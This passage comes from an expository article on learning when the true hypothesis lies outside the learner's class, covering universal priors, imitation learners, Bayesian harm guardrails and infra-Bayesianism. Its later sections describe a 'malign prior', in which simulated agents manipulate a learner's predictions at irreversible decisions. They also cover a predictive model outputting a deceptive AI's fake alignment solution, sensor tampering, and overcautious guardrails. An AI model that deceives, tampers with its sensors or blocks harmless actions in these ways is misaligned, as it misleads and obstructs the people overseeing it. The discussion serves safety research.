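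Researchers usually use the same ratio to rule out individual parameter values, keeping the rest as a range that probably contains the true one. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) explains that this guarantee holds only if the class is right. The class test rejects only when the ratio rules out every value, so for noisy results it is the counterpart of finding an empty version space. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, likewise detect a misspecified class by falsifying every member. The class test also works for much larger classes. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023) tests all log-concave distributions at once, a family of single-peaked shapes that includes the bell curve.

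Rejecting a class doesn't show what is wrong with it. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments, the flat line was the right curve and only the assumption about noise was false, but with enough data a test could still reject the whole class.

### Results on simulated systems

Ma and colleagues tested their method on 400 simulated systems that change over time. In each, the learner started with equations that lacked one kind of mechanism, such as an interaction between two variables or an outside force. Some missing mechanisms were hard to detect at first. For example, a response that levels off at high inputs looks like a straight line at low ones, and in one run the method had to go 2.6 times beyond the original range to detect the difference. Each learner could run up to 32 experiments and succeeded only if it recovered exactly the right mechanism.

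| Method | Mechanisms recovered | Experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| Spread experiments evenly | 47% | 30.9 |
| Experiment where candidates disagree | 57.75% | 28.7 |
| Revise the class when predictions miss badly | 62% | 25.1 |
| Start with an enlarged library of mechanisms | 77% | 26.8 |
| Use the class test, but choose changes and experiments separately | 79.5% | 21.6 |
| Use the class test, and choose changes and experiments together | 89.5% | 18.7 |

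Much of the improvement over following disagreement seems to come from the class test, and choosing changes and experiments together added another 10 points. The method wrongly rejected an adequate starting class 2.1 per cent of the time, within the 2.5 per cent allowed for the first class. It correctly rejected a class that was wrong in a hard-to-see way 80.5 per cent of the time.

In another 200 systems, none of the available changes could express the missing mechanism, such as an abrupt switch between two modes. In 88 per cent of these cases the method reported that its library was insufficient, and in 5.5 per cent it endorsed a false model. With evenly spread experiments and a similar check, the figures were 42 and 31 per cent.

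These are good results, but the researchers built the environments themselves and trained the method on 2,000 others with the same six families of missing mechanism. The learner could also run experiments at will. Ma and colleagues leave expensive and irreversible experiments to future work. These include many of the experiments that would matter most for a system learning what people want, which could not, for example, cause a disaster to find out whether anyone objects.

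### Limits on rejecting flexible classes

Each hypothesis in these simulations specifies how noisy the results should be, so the data can contradict it. A class that can fit almost any data is much harder to reject. Müller and colleagues asked what a test can show about the best rule in a class when the only assumption is that the examples are independent draws from one source.

If no rule in the class fits all n labelled examples, multiplying the best rule's error rate on those examples by α gives a positive lower bound on the error rate of every rule in the class. This bound holds with confidence 1 − α. For example, if the best threshold gets 12 per cent of the labels wrong, then with 95 per cent confidence every threshold is wrong on at least 0.6 per cent of inputs. Müller and colleagues also give a tighter bound.

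If the class can perfectly fit N examples, where N is much larger than n², no valid test can do this. The probability of showing that every rule has some error is at most

α + n²/(2N).

With 1,000 labels and a class that can fit 100 million examples, this is 5.5 per cent. A test that ignored the data and rejected the class at random 5 per cent of the time would do almost as well.

The reason resembles the birthday problem. A world could contain only N examples, all of which some rule in the class fits perfectly. A thousand draws from that world look like a thousand draws from the real one unless an example repeats, and the chance of a repeat in n draws is at most n²/(2N). A test that rejected the class in the real world would therefore usually reject it in the small world too, where rejection would be a mistake.

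Between n and n², whether a test can work depends on the class. A test can work for functions that take a limited number of values, such as regression trees, but not in general for linear functions with many more variables than examples.

A large neural network can memorise a great deal of data, so it may often be impossible to show that its class lacks the intended concept. An audit can find errors in the rule the network learned, but it can't show whether the class contains a better one. That matters because, as Müller and colleagues note, a learner that already has nearly the best rule in its class needs a richer class, while one far from the best may only need more data.

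### When a larger class is worth its price

Even good evidence against a class doesn't settle what the learner should do. Li and colleagues built their environment to separate judging the evidence from choosing a response. A label that contradicts the current threshold may be noise, one or two inputs may be genuine exceptions, the cut-off may have moved, or the true rule may be an interval. The learner can carry on, record an exception for one input, switch to a larger family that includes intervals, or wait for another label. Recording an exception and switching families each carry a penalty, measured in the same units as the score for accurate predictions.

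In a simplified version, the value of expanding now, compared with never expanding, is

H · (p · Δ − (1 − p) · δ) − c,

where H is the number of predictions left, p is the probability that the larger family is needed, Δ is the loss per prediction from doing without it when it is needed, δ is the loss per prediction from using it when it isn't, and c is the price. Suppose p is 0.5, Δ is 0.2 and δ is 0.02. With 20 predictions left, expanding gains 1.8 before its price, so it is worth doing at a price of 1 but not at 4. With 50 left it gains 4.5, and a price of 4 is worth paying. The evidence is the same in every case.

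In one example, a threshold at 4 fits every label except two at 15, and the learner has never seen a label for 16. An interval has a probability of 71 per cent, and a threshold with an exception at 15 has 21 per cent. With a penalty of 4 for expanding the set of candidates and 30 predictions left, the best choice depends on the next input. If it is 16, the learner should wait for the label, because an interval ending at 14 and an exception at 15 predict different labels there. If it is 2, the label won't help decide between them, so the learner should expand at once.

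The main advantage of expanding over recording exceptions lies in inputs the learner hasn't seen. An exception covers one input, while an interval also predicts the labels of others beyond its end. Expanding is better when

n · g · H > c_E − c_p,

where n is the number of inputs that the new rule predicts and no recorded exception covers, g is the average loss per prediction from each of them, and c_E and c_p are the prices of expanding and of recording an exception. With 20 predictions left and exceptions at 0.5 each, expanding is worth a price of up to about 4.5 when two inputs have misbehaved and about 11.7 when five have. Yet one input that repeatedly misbehaves at the top of the range already makes an interval more probable than an exception. A safety designer could count harm in g as well as poor prediction, which would justify expanding on much weaker evidence.

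Small neural networks trained in this environment came within 0.04 to 0.09 nats per episode of the reference policy, which calculates the probabilities exactly. A rule that expanded whenever the evidence passed a fixed threshold lost 1.19 nats, and one with a threshold tuned for each price and horizon lost 0.42. A policy that only counted anomalous inputs, and used no interval rules before it expanded, lost 0.24. So a learner may be able to judge that a larger class is worth opening before it has the new hypotheses, though the researchers calibrated this policy on simulations that included intervals.

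Li and colleagues also tested open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. They gave the models the labels so far, the prices, the number of predictions left and the next input. The models' decisions barely responded to the evidence. In one series, the probability of expanding differed by at most 0.01 between the four causes. But when the researchers asked the same models to predict labels, the predictions had moved towards those of the interval rule at 53 to 65 per cent of the points where expanding was best. Ten of the thirteen models never chose to expand at those points.

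The models may not have found the interval rule. A learner that has found it changes its predictions only beyond the end of the interval, but the language models also changed theirs well below that point, much as if the threshold had moved. When the researchers stated the expected gain from expanding, every model became more likely to expand as the gain rose, but eleven ignored the price of expanding and the number of predictions left. Three models that could reason at length weighed all three factors roughly correctly. When they had to work out the gain from the labels, only one of the three finished its reasoning, and it failed to work out the gain. This study is also a preprint. It used sixteen inputs and one richer family, and its result for reasoning from labels alone rests on that one model.

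### Who supplies the new hypotheses

In both preprints, the researchers supplied the new hypotheses in advance. Li and colleagues supplied the intervals. Ma and colleagues wrote a list of permitted changes, including new terms in the equations, time delays, a hidden variable and different ways of measuring the result, and let the method combine up to three. Realizability then becomes the assumption that some combination of changes on the list produces a class that contains the truth. When none does, the method can report the problem but, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it can't invent an unrestricted new representation.

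A learner in that position has no candidate it can trust, so the safe course is to abstain on everything until someone extends the class. The person who gave the labels may know what is missing. The woman who pushed the coffee away could tell the robot arm that she didn't want it near her, but an engineer would still have to turn "near her" into a feature the robot could measure. Language models can also propose hypotheses, but they may overlook the same things as the learner.

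The alternative is to include every hypothesis from the start, so that nobody has to notice that one is missing. This takes more computation, even with a modest library. Ma and colleagues' learner that started with an enlarged library had to fit 422 candidate models per system, while the one that changed its hypothesis class in response to evidence had to fit 46.

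## Universal priors and what they cost

Ma and colleagues' method could indicate that its library of mechanisms was too small, but only a person could add to the library. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a class that nobody has to extend, because it contains every program a computer can run. Realizability then requires only that the process behind the data be computable, meaning that some program can reproduce it. This is a much weaker assumption than that a concept is a threshold or that a goal is a weighted sum of known features.

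### Weighting programs by length

Solomonoff's prior is defined over the programs of a fixed general-purpose computer, the "universal machine". Each program is a string of bits that calculates the probability of the next observation from the earlier ones, so each is a hypothesis. The prior gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. No program forms the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1.

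The learner predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses. Let K(ν) be the length of the shortest program for a hypothesis ν, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The average gives a sequence of observations x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses and ν(x) is the probability of x under ν. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. If μ is the truth, then

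ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

This property is called dominance, and it limits how many wrong guesses the learner can make. Suppose the truth is a fixed sequence of yeses and noes, and the learner always guesses whichever answer it thinks more probable. Whenever it guesses wrong, it gave the true answer a probability of at most one half, so ξ(x) at least halves. But μ gives the true sequence a probability of 1, so ξ(x) never falls below 2^(−K(μ)). The learner therefore makes at most K(μ) wrong guesses. If a 50-bit program generates the sequence, the learner makes at most 50 mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

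When the truth is random, KL divergence takes the place of wrong guesses. By dominance, the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) is never more than 2^K(μ), so the total evidence for μ over ξ can't exceed K(μ) · ln 2 nats. This total is the sum of the evidence from each observation, which gives

Σ E[D(μ‖ξ) at step t] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2, summing over all steps t.

If the truth takes 50 bits to describe, a learner with a universal prior loses at most about 35 nats in total, however many observations it sees. The learner that considered only 0.3 and 0.6 for a fair coin lost 0.020 nats per toss, so its total loss would eventually exceed any such limit.

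Dominance holds for every computable hypothesis ν, whether or not ν is true. On any data, the learner's total loss exceeds that of ν by at most K(ν) · ln 2 nats. So the learner predicts almost as well as the best program even in a world that no program can reproduce, and the guarantee covers the agnostic case as well as the realizable one.

According to *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023), a learner can keep its mistakes finite, with a limit that depends only on which hypothesis is true, exactly when the hypothesis class is a countable union of online-learnable classes. "Countable" means that the classes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A class is online-learnable if some learner has a single limit on its mistakes that holds for every hypothesis in the class. The class of all programs qualifies because programs are finite strings, so they can be listed, and a class containing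 just one program is trivially learnable. The class of all yes/no rules on the whole numbers does not qualify, because for any learner it contains a rule that gives the opposite of every guess the learner makes.

### No computer can run it

Solomonoff's learner depends on what every program will output. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them. A faster computer would not help, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in an argument published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can run that predictor at each step and output the opposite of its guess. The second program's sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every step of it wrong.

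For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever digit has come up more often so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. The opposing sequence starts with 1, since the predictor guesses 0. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, which restores the tie. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. It is a simple pattern, but this predictor gets every digit wrong. A better predictor would learn the alternating sequence, but some other sequence would defeat it in the same way.

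*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that prediction with Solomonoff's exact prior is guaranteed to learn every computable sequence, but no scientist or AI system can use it. Computable approximations lose that guarantee.

Something like the opposing program can arise in practice. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks to look American after learning that the army has deployed the classifier, and note that spammers already change their messages in response to spam filters. In both cases, the data depend on the learner's behaviour.

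Solomonoff's exact learner also has an opposing sequence, on which it is wrong at every step. This sequence can't be computable, because the learner makes only finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence. The class of all programs therefore leaves out at least one kind of world, one in which something can predict the learner perfectly and work against it.

### Learners that predict one another

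Game theorists met the same problem when they studied players who learn about each other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat a game indefinitely. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies and always makes the best move given their beliefs. If each player's prior gives some positive weight to what the others actually do (a "grain of truth"), their play approaches an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. The hard part is finding a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

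Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Their example class contains the strategy "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever" and, for each t, the strategy "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best response to any beliefs about this class is also in the class, so the class contains a grain of truth. If tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added to the class, the best response is no longer in it. They remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

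Their solution gives every program access to a "reflective oracle", which answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. Suppose a program uses the oracle to find out which of 1 and 0 is its own likelier output, and then outputs the other one. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random with equal odds, and the program outputs 1 half the time. A learner can then predict Putnam's contrary program as well as anyone could, by giving each output a probability of one half.

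With such an oracle, the class contains every computable strategy and also the best responses for a wide range of priors over the class. The oracle is not computable, but a computer can approximate it with a procedure whose answers eventually settle, though nobody can tell when they have. Having a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good behaviour in an unknown environment, because a player who avoids an action it believes is risky never finds out whether it is. Leike and colleagues address this problem with Thompson sampling, in which the player draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true.

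According to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it relied on Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer had assumed ordinary Bayesian players. Wyeth and colleagues give a proof for Bayesian players in a known repeated game. Their solution requires all the players to use the same oracle, which is a reasonable idealisation for a theory of games but is not available to a person teaching a machine.

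### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A hypothesis that takes 50 bits on one machine may take thousands on another. The difference is bounded, because a program on the second machine can start with a translator that imitates the first. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, the limit of 50 mistakes becomes 1,050. The extra 1,000 is the same for every hypothesis and does not grow with the data.

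The choice of universal machine can still matter a great deal early on. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that for any short sequence and any continuation, some universal machine leads the learner to predict that continuation. The learner with all 65,536 rules on the numbers 1 to 16 had 16,384 left after two labels. A designer could pick any one of these and build a machine on which it has a one-bit program, and the learner would then strongly favour that rule. According to the treatise, it is hard to agree on one "natural" machine, because that means agreeing on a natural way to encode information. The treatise suggests lengthening the sequence by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the data, since the choice of machine matters less for a long sequence.

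The constant does not protect a learner that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky or hostile choice of machine can drastically misdirect AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the best expected reward under a universal prior. Suppose the machine gives a very short program to a world in which any action except sitting still leads to permanent disaster. The agent sits still, and nothing it then observes counts against that hypothesis. A predictor would see the outcome whatever it predicted, but this agent, like the bar owner's KWIK learner, never gets the evidence that would correct it.

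Leike and Hutter also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. For any policy, the class contains an environment that favours it, so Pareto optimality can't distinguish good agents from bad ones.

### Some program always disagrees

A learner that keeps every program that fits the labels, and answers only when those programs all agree, will never answer a new question. For any program p that it keeps and any unlabelled input x, a slightly longer program copies p on every input except x, where it gives the opposite answer. The longer program fits every label that p fits, so the learner keeps it too, and the two disagree on x. This is the extreme case of Khani and colleagues' result that enlarging the class can remove safe inputs but never add them, because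 the only safe inputs left are those the person has already labelled.

The two programs have very different weights, however. If the exception takes 50 extra bits, the longer program has about one part in 10^15 of the weight of p. It hardly changes a weighted average, but if the hypotheses must be unanimous, its disagreement alone blocks an answer. Exceptions that begin at a certain time take fewer bits. A program that copies p for a million observations and then reverses every answer needs only about 20 bits to store the starting time, plus a fixed number for the instruction. The obvious fix is to ignore hypotheses with too little weight.

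### Imitating a person with a cut-off

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, built this repair into a learner that imitates a person and can ask the person to act instead. Its hypotheses are models of the person, each giving a probability to every action in every situation. One class they suggest contains all the programs that compute these probabilities in time proportional to the length of the history, with each program weighted by 2^(−program length). The time limit makes the learner computable, but the class is no longer guaranteed to contain a model of every person whose behavior is computable.

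The learner ranks the models by posterior weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the heavier ones. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, and asks with the remaining probability. Suppose it keeps two models. One gives action A 70 per cent and action B 30 per cent, and the other gives each 50 per cent. The learner takes A 50 per cent of the time, takes B 30 per cent of the time, and asks the remaining 20 per cent of the time.

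If the true model is among those kept, the learner is never more likely to take an action unaided than the person would be to take it, so it never does anything on its own that the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model is kept forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million, an α of one in a hundred million makes that probability at least 99 per cent.

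If α is too high, the learner drops the intervals in the threshold example. Suppose a threshold rule takes 5 bits and an interval rule takes 9. After the labels 3→no and 4→yes, "x is at least 4" has 16 times the weight of each of the 13 surviving intervals. With α = 0.1, even the first interval fails, because it has only 1/17 of the combined weight of itself and the threshold. The learner keeps only the threshold and answers yes on 15 and 16, the same mistake it made when intervals were missing from its class. With α = 0.01, all the intervals stay, since even the last has 1/29 of the combined weight of all 14 rules, and the learner asks about 15.

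A low α costs questions. The bound that Cohen and colleagues prove is on the probability of asking, θ, at each step:

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so the learner asks less and less often. But α has to be smaller than w, so the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. If the person's model takes 50 bits, 1/w⁴ is 2^200, while an ordinary averaging learner faces a limit of 50 mistakes. They call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

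In a toy example, the learner did much better than the bound. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom wants four features with certain frequencies, such as a Michelin star every time or vegetarian options a third of the time. There are 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits after finding strong evidence that the recommendations follow the wrong frequencies. With α set at 10^(−14), the learner asked about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, compared with a bound of about 2 × 10^50, and no client quit in 20 runs. In more than half of the steps, no client wanted anything.

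They also prove that an event that is very unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the learner in charge. This is reassuring for events the person would never cause, but the bound is very weak for events that are merely rare. In the toy example, over 32,768 steps, the bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability with the person in charge has more than 10^19 zeros after the decimal point.

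All these results assume that the class contains the true model. Cohen and colleagues write that this is infeasible in many contexts, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. Choosing α also requires an estimate of w, the prior weight of the true model, and they give no general advice on how to estimate it. A designer who guesses too high excludes the true model, and the learner's behaviour may not reveal the error.

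### Trusting the most cautious theory

A related proposal uses a Bayesian learner to block another system's dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the learner's hypotheses, which it calls theories, to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the correct member is in the minority, a vote may approve a harmful action, so it is safer to follow whichever plausible member predicts the most harm.

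The plausible theories are those that pass the same cut-off α, and the estimate of harm is the highest chance that any of them gives. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds this estimate, even if the data change over time. Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, and give an action a 0.1, 1 and 40 per cent chance of harm. The weighted average is about 2.3 per cent. With α = 0.04, all three theories are plausible and the estimate is 40 per cent. With α = 0.1, the third theory is excluded and the estimate is 1 per cent, which is lower than the average.

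Bengio and colleagues tested such a guardrail on a simulated game with ten actions, each with its own average reward. The game ended in an explosion if a reward went above a set level, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. The true reward rule was always among the 1,024 candidates. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. It therefore brought no clear gain over the average in this test, even with the true rule among the candidates.

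They list overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. These theories are like the programs that copy p everywhere except on x. A theory that predicts disaster from one untried action fits all the past data, and only its low weight keeps it from blocking the action.

They also describe two theories that evidence can't separate while the sensors work. Under one, the harm signal means that harm has happened, and under the other it means that the sensors have recorded harm. If someone tampers with the sensors, the data start to favour the second theory, which is wrong. Further learning would therefore not fix the problem, but a guardrail that keeps both theories can still block the first act of tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm. This again works only if the right theory is in the class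 and above the cut-off.

Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing from the candidates, the learner's belief concentrates on the theories nearest to it, as Berk found. Their bound on harm does not apply in that case, because the nearest theory is the one that best predicts the observations, and it may be badly wrong about harm that has never occurred.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose training a system to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error and the factor by which training can increase that share. But the theorem defines danger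 by the posterior, not by the real world, so the realizability assumption now bears on whether the posterior is right. They state that the posterior can be mistaken because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, and that their theorems leave open whether it identifies the relevant hazards.

### Programs that contain reasoning agents

A universal prior includes programs that simulate entire universes, some of which may contain intelligent beings. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that such beings could control the learner's predictions, and Mark Xu developed the argument in 2020. For this reason, they say the prior may be "malign".

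The argument starts from the premise that a universe with simple laws has a short program, even if what happens in it is complicated. Some of these universes last long enough and have enough resources for their inhabitants to work out that learners elsewhere use a universal prior to make important decisions, which the inhabitants may want to influence. A program can make predictions by simulating a universe and reading out whatever appears at a certain place in it. So the inhabitants could pick a place that is easy to describe and use it to write accurate predictions of what some learner will observe. The program that reads from that place would then fit the learner's data perfectly. When an important decision came up, the inhabitants would write a different prediction to influence it.

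Such a hypothesis might outweigh the honest one because it may need fewer bits to specify where to read the learner's data. Suppose the laws and starting state of a universe take 200 bits to describe. The honest hypothesis also has to locate the learner's camera in our universe, which might take 150 bits, for a total of 350. The inhabitants' hypothesis needs 200 bits for their universe and perhaps 20 for a conspicuous region to read from. If they write predictions there for a million different learners, picking out the right one takes about 20 more, for a total of 240. Their hypothesis then has 2^110 times the weight of the honest one. It needs fewer bits because the inhabitants have worked out for themselves which cameras matter. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how to calculate the real ones. If locating the camera took only 30 bits, the honest hypothesis would be 1,024 times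 heavier.

Several premises are open to doubt. The inhabitants have to care about what happens in a world they will never visit, and spend resources on it. Groups with different aims might make conflicting predictions that cancel out, unless they bargain. And since no real system can compute the universal prior, they have little reason to target it. The argument matters in practice only if real systems resemble the ideal closely enough to have the same weakness.

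Dominance also limits the damage. If the honest hypothesis is 350 bits long, the learner makes at most 350 wrong yes/no predictions, whatever their cause. A hypothesis also loses weight each time it gives a low probability to what happens. But the inhabitants could save their false predictions for decisions that can't be undone, where even one may do serious damage.

A limit on running time would exclude programs that simulate a universe in detail, including an exact simulation of our own, so the intended hypothesis would have to be an approximation. Placing prior knowledge before the data, as the 2011 treatise suggests, would not rule out the inhabitants' hypothesis if they predicted that knowledge correctly too.

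Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's rule gives a stronger defence. Their learner gives an action no more probability than the lowest that any kept model assigns to it. If the true model is among those kept, a manipulated model can make the learner ask a question but can't make it act. To guarantee that the true model is kept, α has to be well below that model's prior weight of 2^(−350). The bound on the number of questions then includes a factor of more than 2^1,400, so the defence works in theory but could require more questions than anyone could answer.

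Bengio and colleagues mention a posterior that explains the data through a hidden strategic actor. They reply that sustained harm would require a predictor to depart from the posterior in many coordinated ways, which is rare among the predictors that training could produce. This doesn't cover a posterior that has come to favour the manipulators' hypothesis, because a predictor could then cause sustained harm without departing from it. Their argument excludes that case by assuming that the posterior, used with the guardrail, is safe enough.

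A similar danger can arise without a strange prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking a predictive model for text from a future in which someone has published a full solution to AI alignment. The model could be entirely accurate and still predict that the most likely author is a deceptive AI that wrote the "solution" to manipulate its readers. It would then output its best guess at that text. Here the reasoning agents are in our own future, and the honest hypothesis itself contains them.

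### A joint distribution over answers

Taylor and colleagues describe another way to represent ambiguity, which they credit to Christiano and which needs no list of hypotheses. The learner has a single joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of answers to all possible questions. Suppose that for the inputs 15 and 16 it assigns 60 per cent to "yes, yes", 35 per cent to "no, no" and 5 per cent to "no, yes". The probability of yes on 16 is then 65 per cent. If the person answers no on 15, the learner lowers that probability to 5 in 40, or 12.5 per cent, without considering any rule that might connect the two answers.

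Taylor and colleagues suggest that useful guarantees may be possible if the distribution contains a grain of truth, meaning that it is a mixture of a good distribution and some others. Dominance shows how such a guarantee could work for yes/no questions. Suppose the good part has weight w and always predicts the person's answers correctly. Its weight never falls, so the mixture always gives the true answer a probability of at least w. If the learner answers only when the other answer has a probability below w, and asks the person otherwise, it will never make a mistake, even if manipulators control all the remaining weight.

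The number of questions is limited too. The learner asks only when both answers have probability at least w, so each reply multiplies the probability of the answers so far by at most 1 − w. That probability can't fall below w, so the learner asks at most ln(1/w)/(−ln(1 − w)) questions. The limit is 458 if w is 1 per cent, and about 4 × 10^16 if the good part is a 50-bit program under Solomonoff's prior.

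The learner therefore has the same drawback as the others, but it also has a practical advantage. The joint distribution can come from an opaque system such as a neural network, which has no explicit hypotheses to compare, and the good part has to predict the person's answers but need not describe the world that produces them. The learner still needs the grain of truth, and the designer still has to choose a threshold no higher than w without knowing w. Taylor and colleagues add that reasoning with a full joint distribution is intractable, so any real system would have to approximate it.

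## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A universal prior keeps the truth among the candidates by making the learner bigger than anything it has to learn about. In *Embedded Agency*, a MIRI survey of open problems, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that a real learner is smaller than the world it has to learn about. Someone playing a video game may be able to hold in mind the whole game and every other game it might turn out to be. But a learner in the physical world is part of what it has to model. A complete model of the world would include a complete model of the learner, which would already be as big as the learner, so the world model can't fit inside the learner.

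A learner inside the world may also face something like Putnam's contrary program. Demski and Garrabrant imagine builders who look at a map of an unfinished road and then deliberately build the road differently, so no map can be right.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that even a small learner could know the true laws of physics and the world's starting state. But it couldn't work out what they imply for its next observation, and Bayes' rule requires a probability for that observation under every hypothesis.

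Even if none of its hypotheses is true, a Bayesian learner predicts nearly as well as the best of them, by the dominance argument. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages and causes may be wrong.

### A sequence with half a rule

Suppose a learner watches a sequence of 0s and 1s in which every even-position digit is 1 and the odd-position digits come from a method the learner can't express. The learner has two hypotheses. Under A, each digit is 1 with probability 0.9, and under B, each digit is a fair coin toss. A predicts the even-position digits much better than B does.

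Each pair of digits, an odd-numbered one and then an even-numbered one, has a probability of 0.25 under B. Under A, the pair 0, 1 has a probability of 0.09, so it multiplies the odds for B by about 2.8. The pair 1, 1 has a probability of 0.81 under A, so it multiplies the odds for A by 3.24. If the first 20 odd-numbered digits are all 0, the odds for B reach about 750 million to one. The learner then gives the next even-numbered digit only a 50 per cent chance of being 1, though all 20 so far have been 1. If the next 20 odd-numbered digits are all 1, the odds become 22 to 1 for A.

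Adding a hypothesis C, under which even digits are always 1 and odd digits are fair coin tosses, fixes this but causes a different problem. Suppose the learner can pay 40p to bet that the next digit is 1, and gets £1 if it is. Under C, a bet on an odd digit gains 10p on average, so a learner that believes C will take it. The person choosing the odd digits can write 0 every time and win 40p from each of these bets. The learner also becomes more confident in C, because each pair of digits has a probability of 0.5 under C and less under A and B.

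The alternative is a hypothesis that covers only the even digits. Formally, it is the set of all probability distributions over sequences in which every even digit is 1. Some members of the set make the odd digits random, some make them all 0, and some make them depend on the learner's bets. Such a set is called a credal set if it is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). The learner judges each action by its worst expected reward over the set K, and picks the action for which this is highest:

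best action = argmax over a of [min over P in K of E_P(reward of a)].

On an odd digit, the worst case is that the digit is certain to be 0, so betting would lose 40p and the learner declines. On an even digit, every member of the set gives a gain of 60p, so the learner bets.

The learner can find the rule for the digits in even positions by elimination. Suppose it starts with three partial hypotheses: these digits are all 1, all 0, or alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1. If they are in fact all 1, the first one rules out "all 0" and the second rules out alternation. The digits in odd positions rule out nothing, so whoever chooses them can't mislead the learner about the even positions.

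Sets of distributions also explain some human choices. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gives the Ellsberg paradox as an example. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet that pays $100 for drawing a given colour less on the second urn than on the first, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red can account for this, because the expected values of the red and black bets on an urn always add up to $100, so they can't both be below $50. If the probability of red in the second urn can be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, the worst-case expected value of either bet is $30, compared with $50 for the first urn.

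### What replaces realizability

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this idea into infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a framework for handling non-realizability in reinforcement learning. In Appel and Kosoy (2025), *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a hypothesis M gives each action a a convex set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. In each round the environment can pick any distribution in the set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. M is true if the environment always picks from these sets. Realizability requires only that some hypothesis in the class be true, and several may be true at once.

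The learner's regret against a true hypothesis M over T rounds is

T · max over a of [min over P in M(a) of E_P(reward)] − the learner's expected total reward.

The first term is what someone could guarantee if they knew M but not what the environment would do within it. So if a learner's regret against every hypothesis grows more slowly than T, the learner does, on average, at least about as well as the strongest guarantee that any true hypothesis in its class supports.

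Kosoy's thesis illustrates this with a city that has to set its traffic lights. The number of residents driving out for the evening is steady on average, but how they split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and even the lights. A hypothesis can fix the expected total and leave the split open. For problems like this, in which a system of linear constraints fixes the sets, Kosoy proved that regret over T rounds can be limited to growth like √T, ignoring logarithms. Appel and Kosoy reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class. They also proved √T growth for a standard kind of reinforcement learning with finitely many states, where the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). For a million rounds, ignoring other factors, the new bound is 1,000 and the earlier one is 10,000.

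### Updating without abandoning a plan

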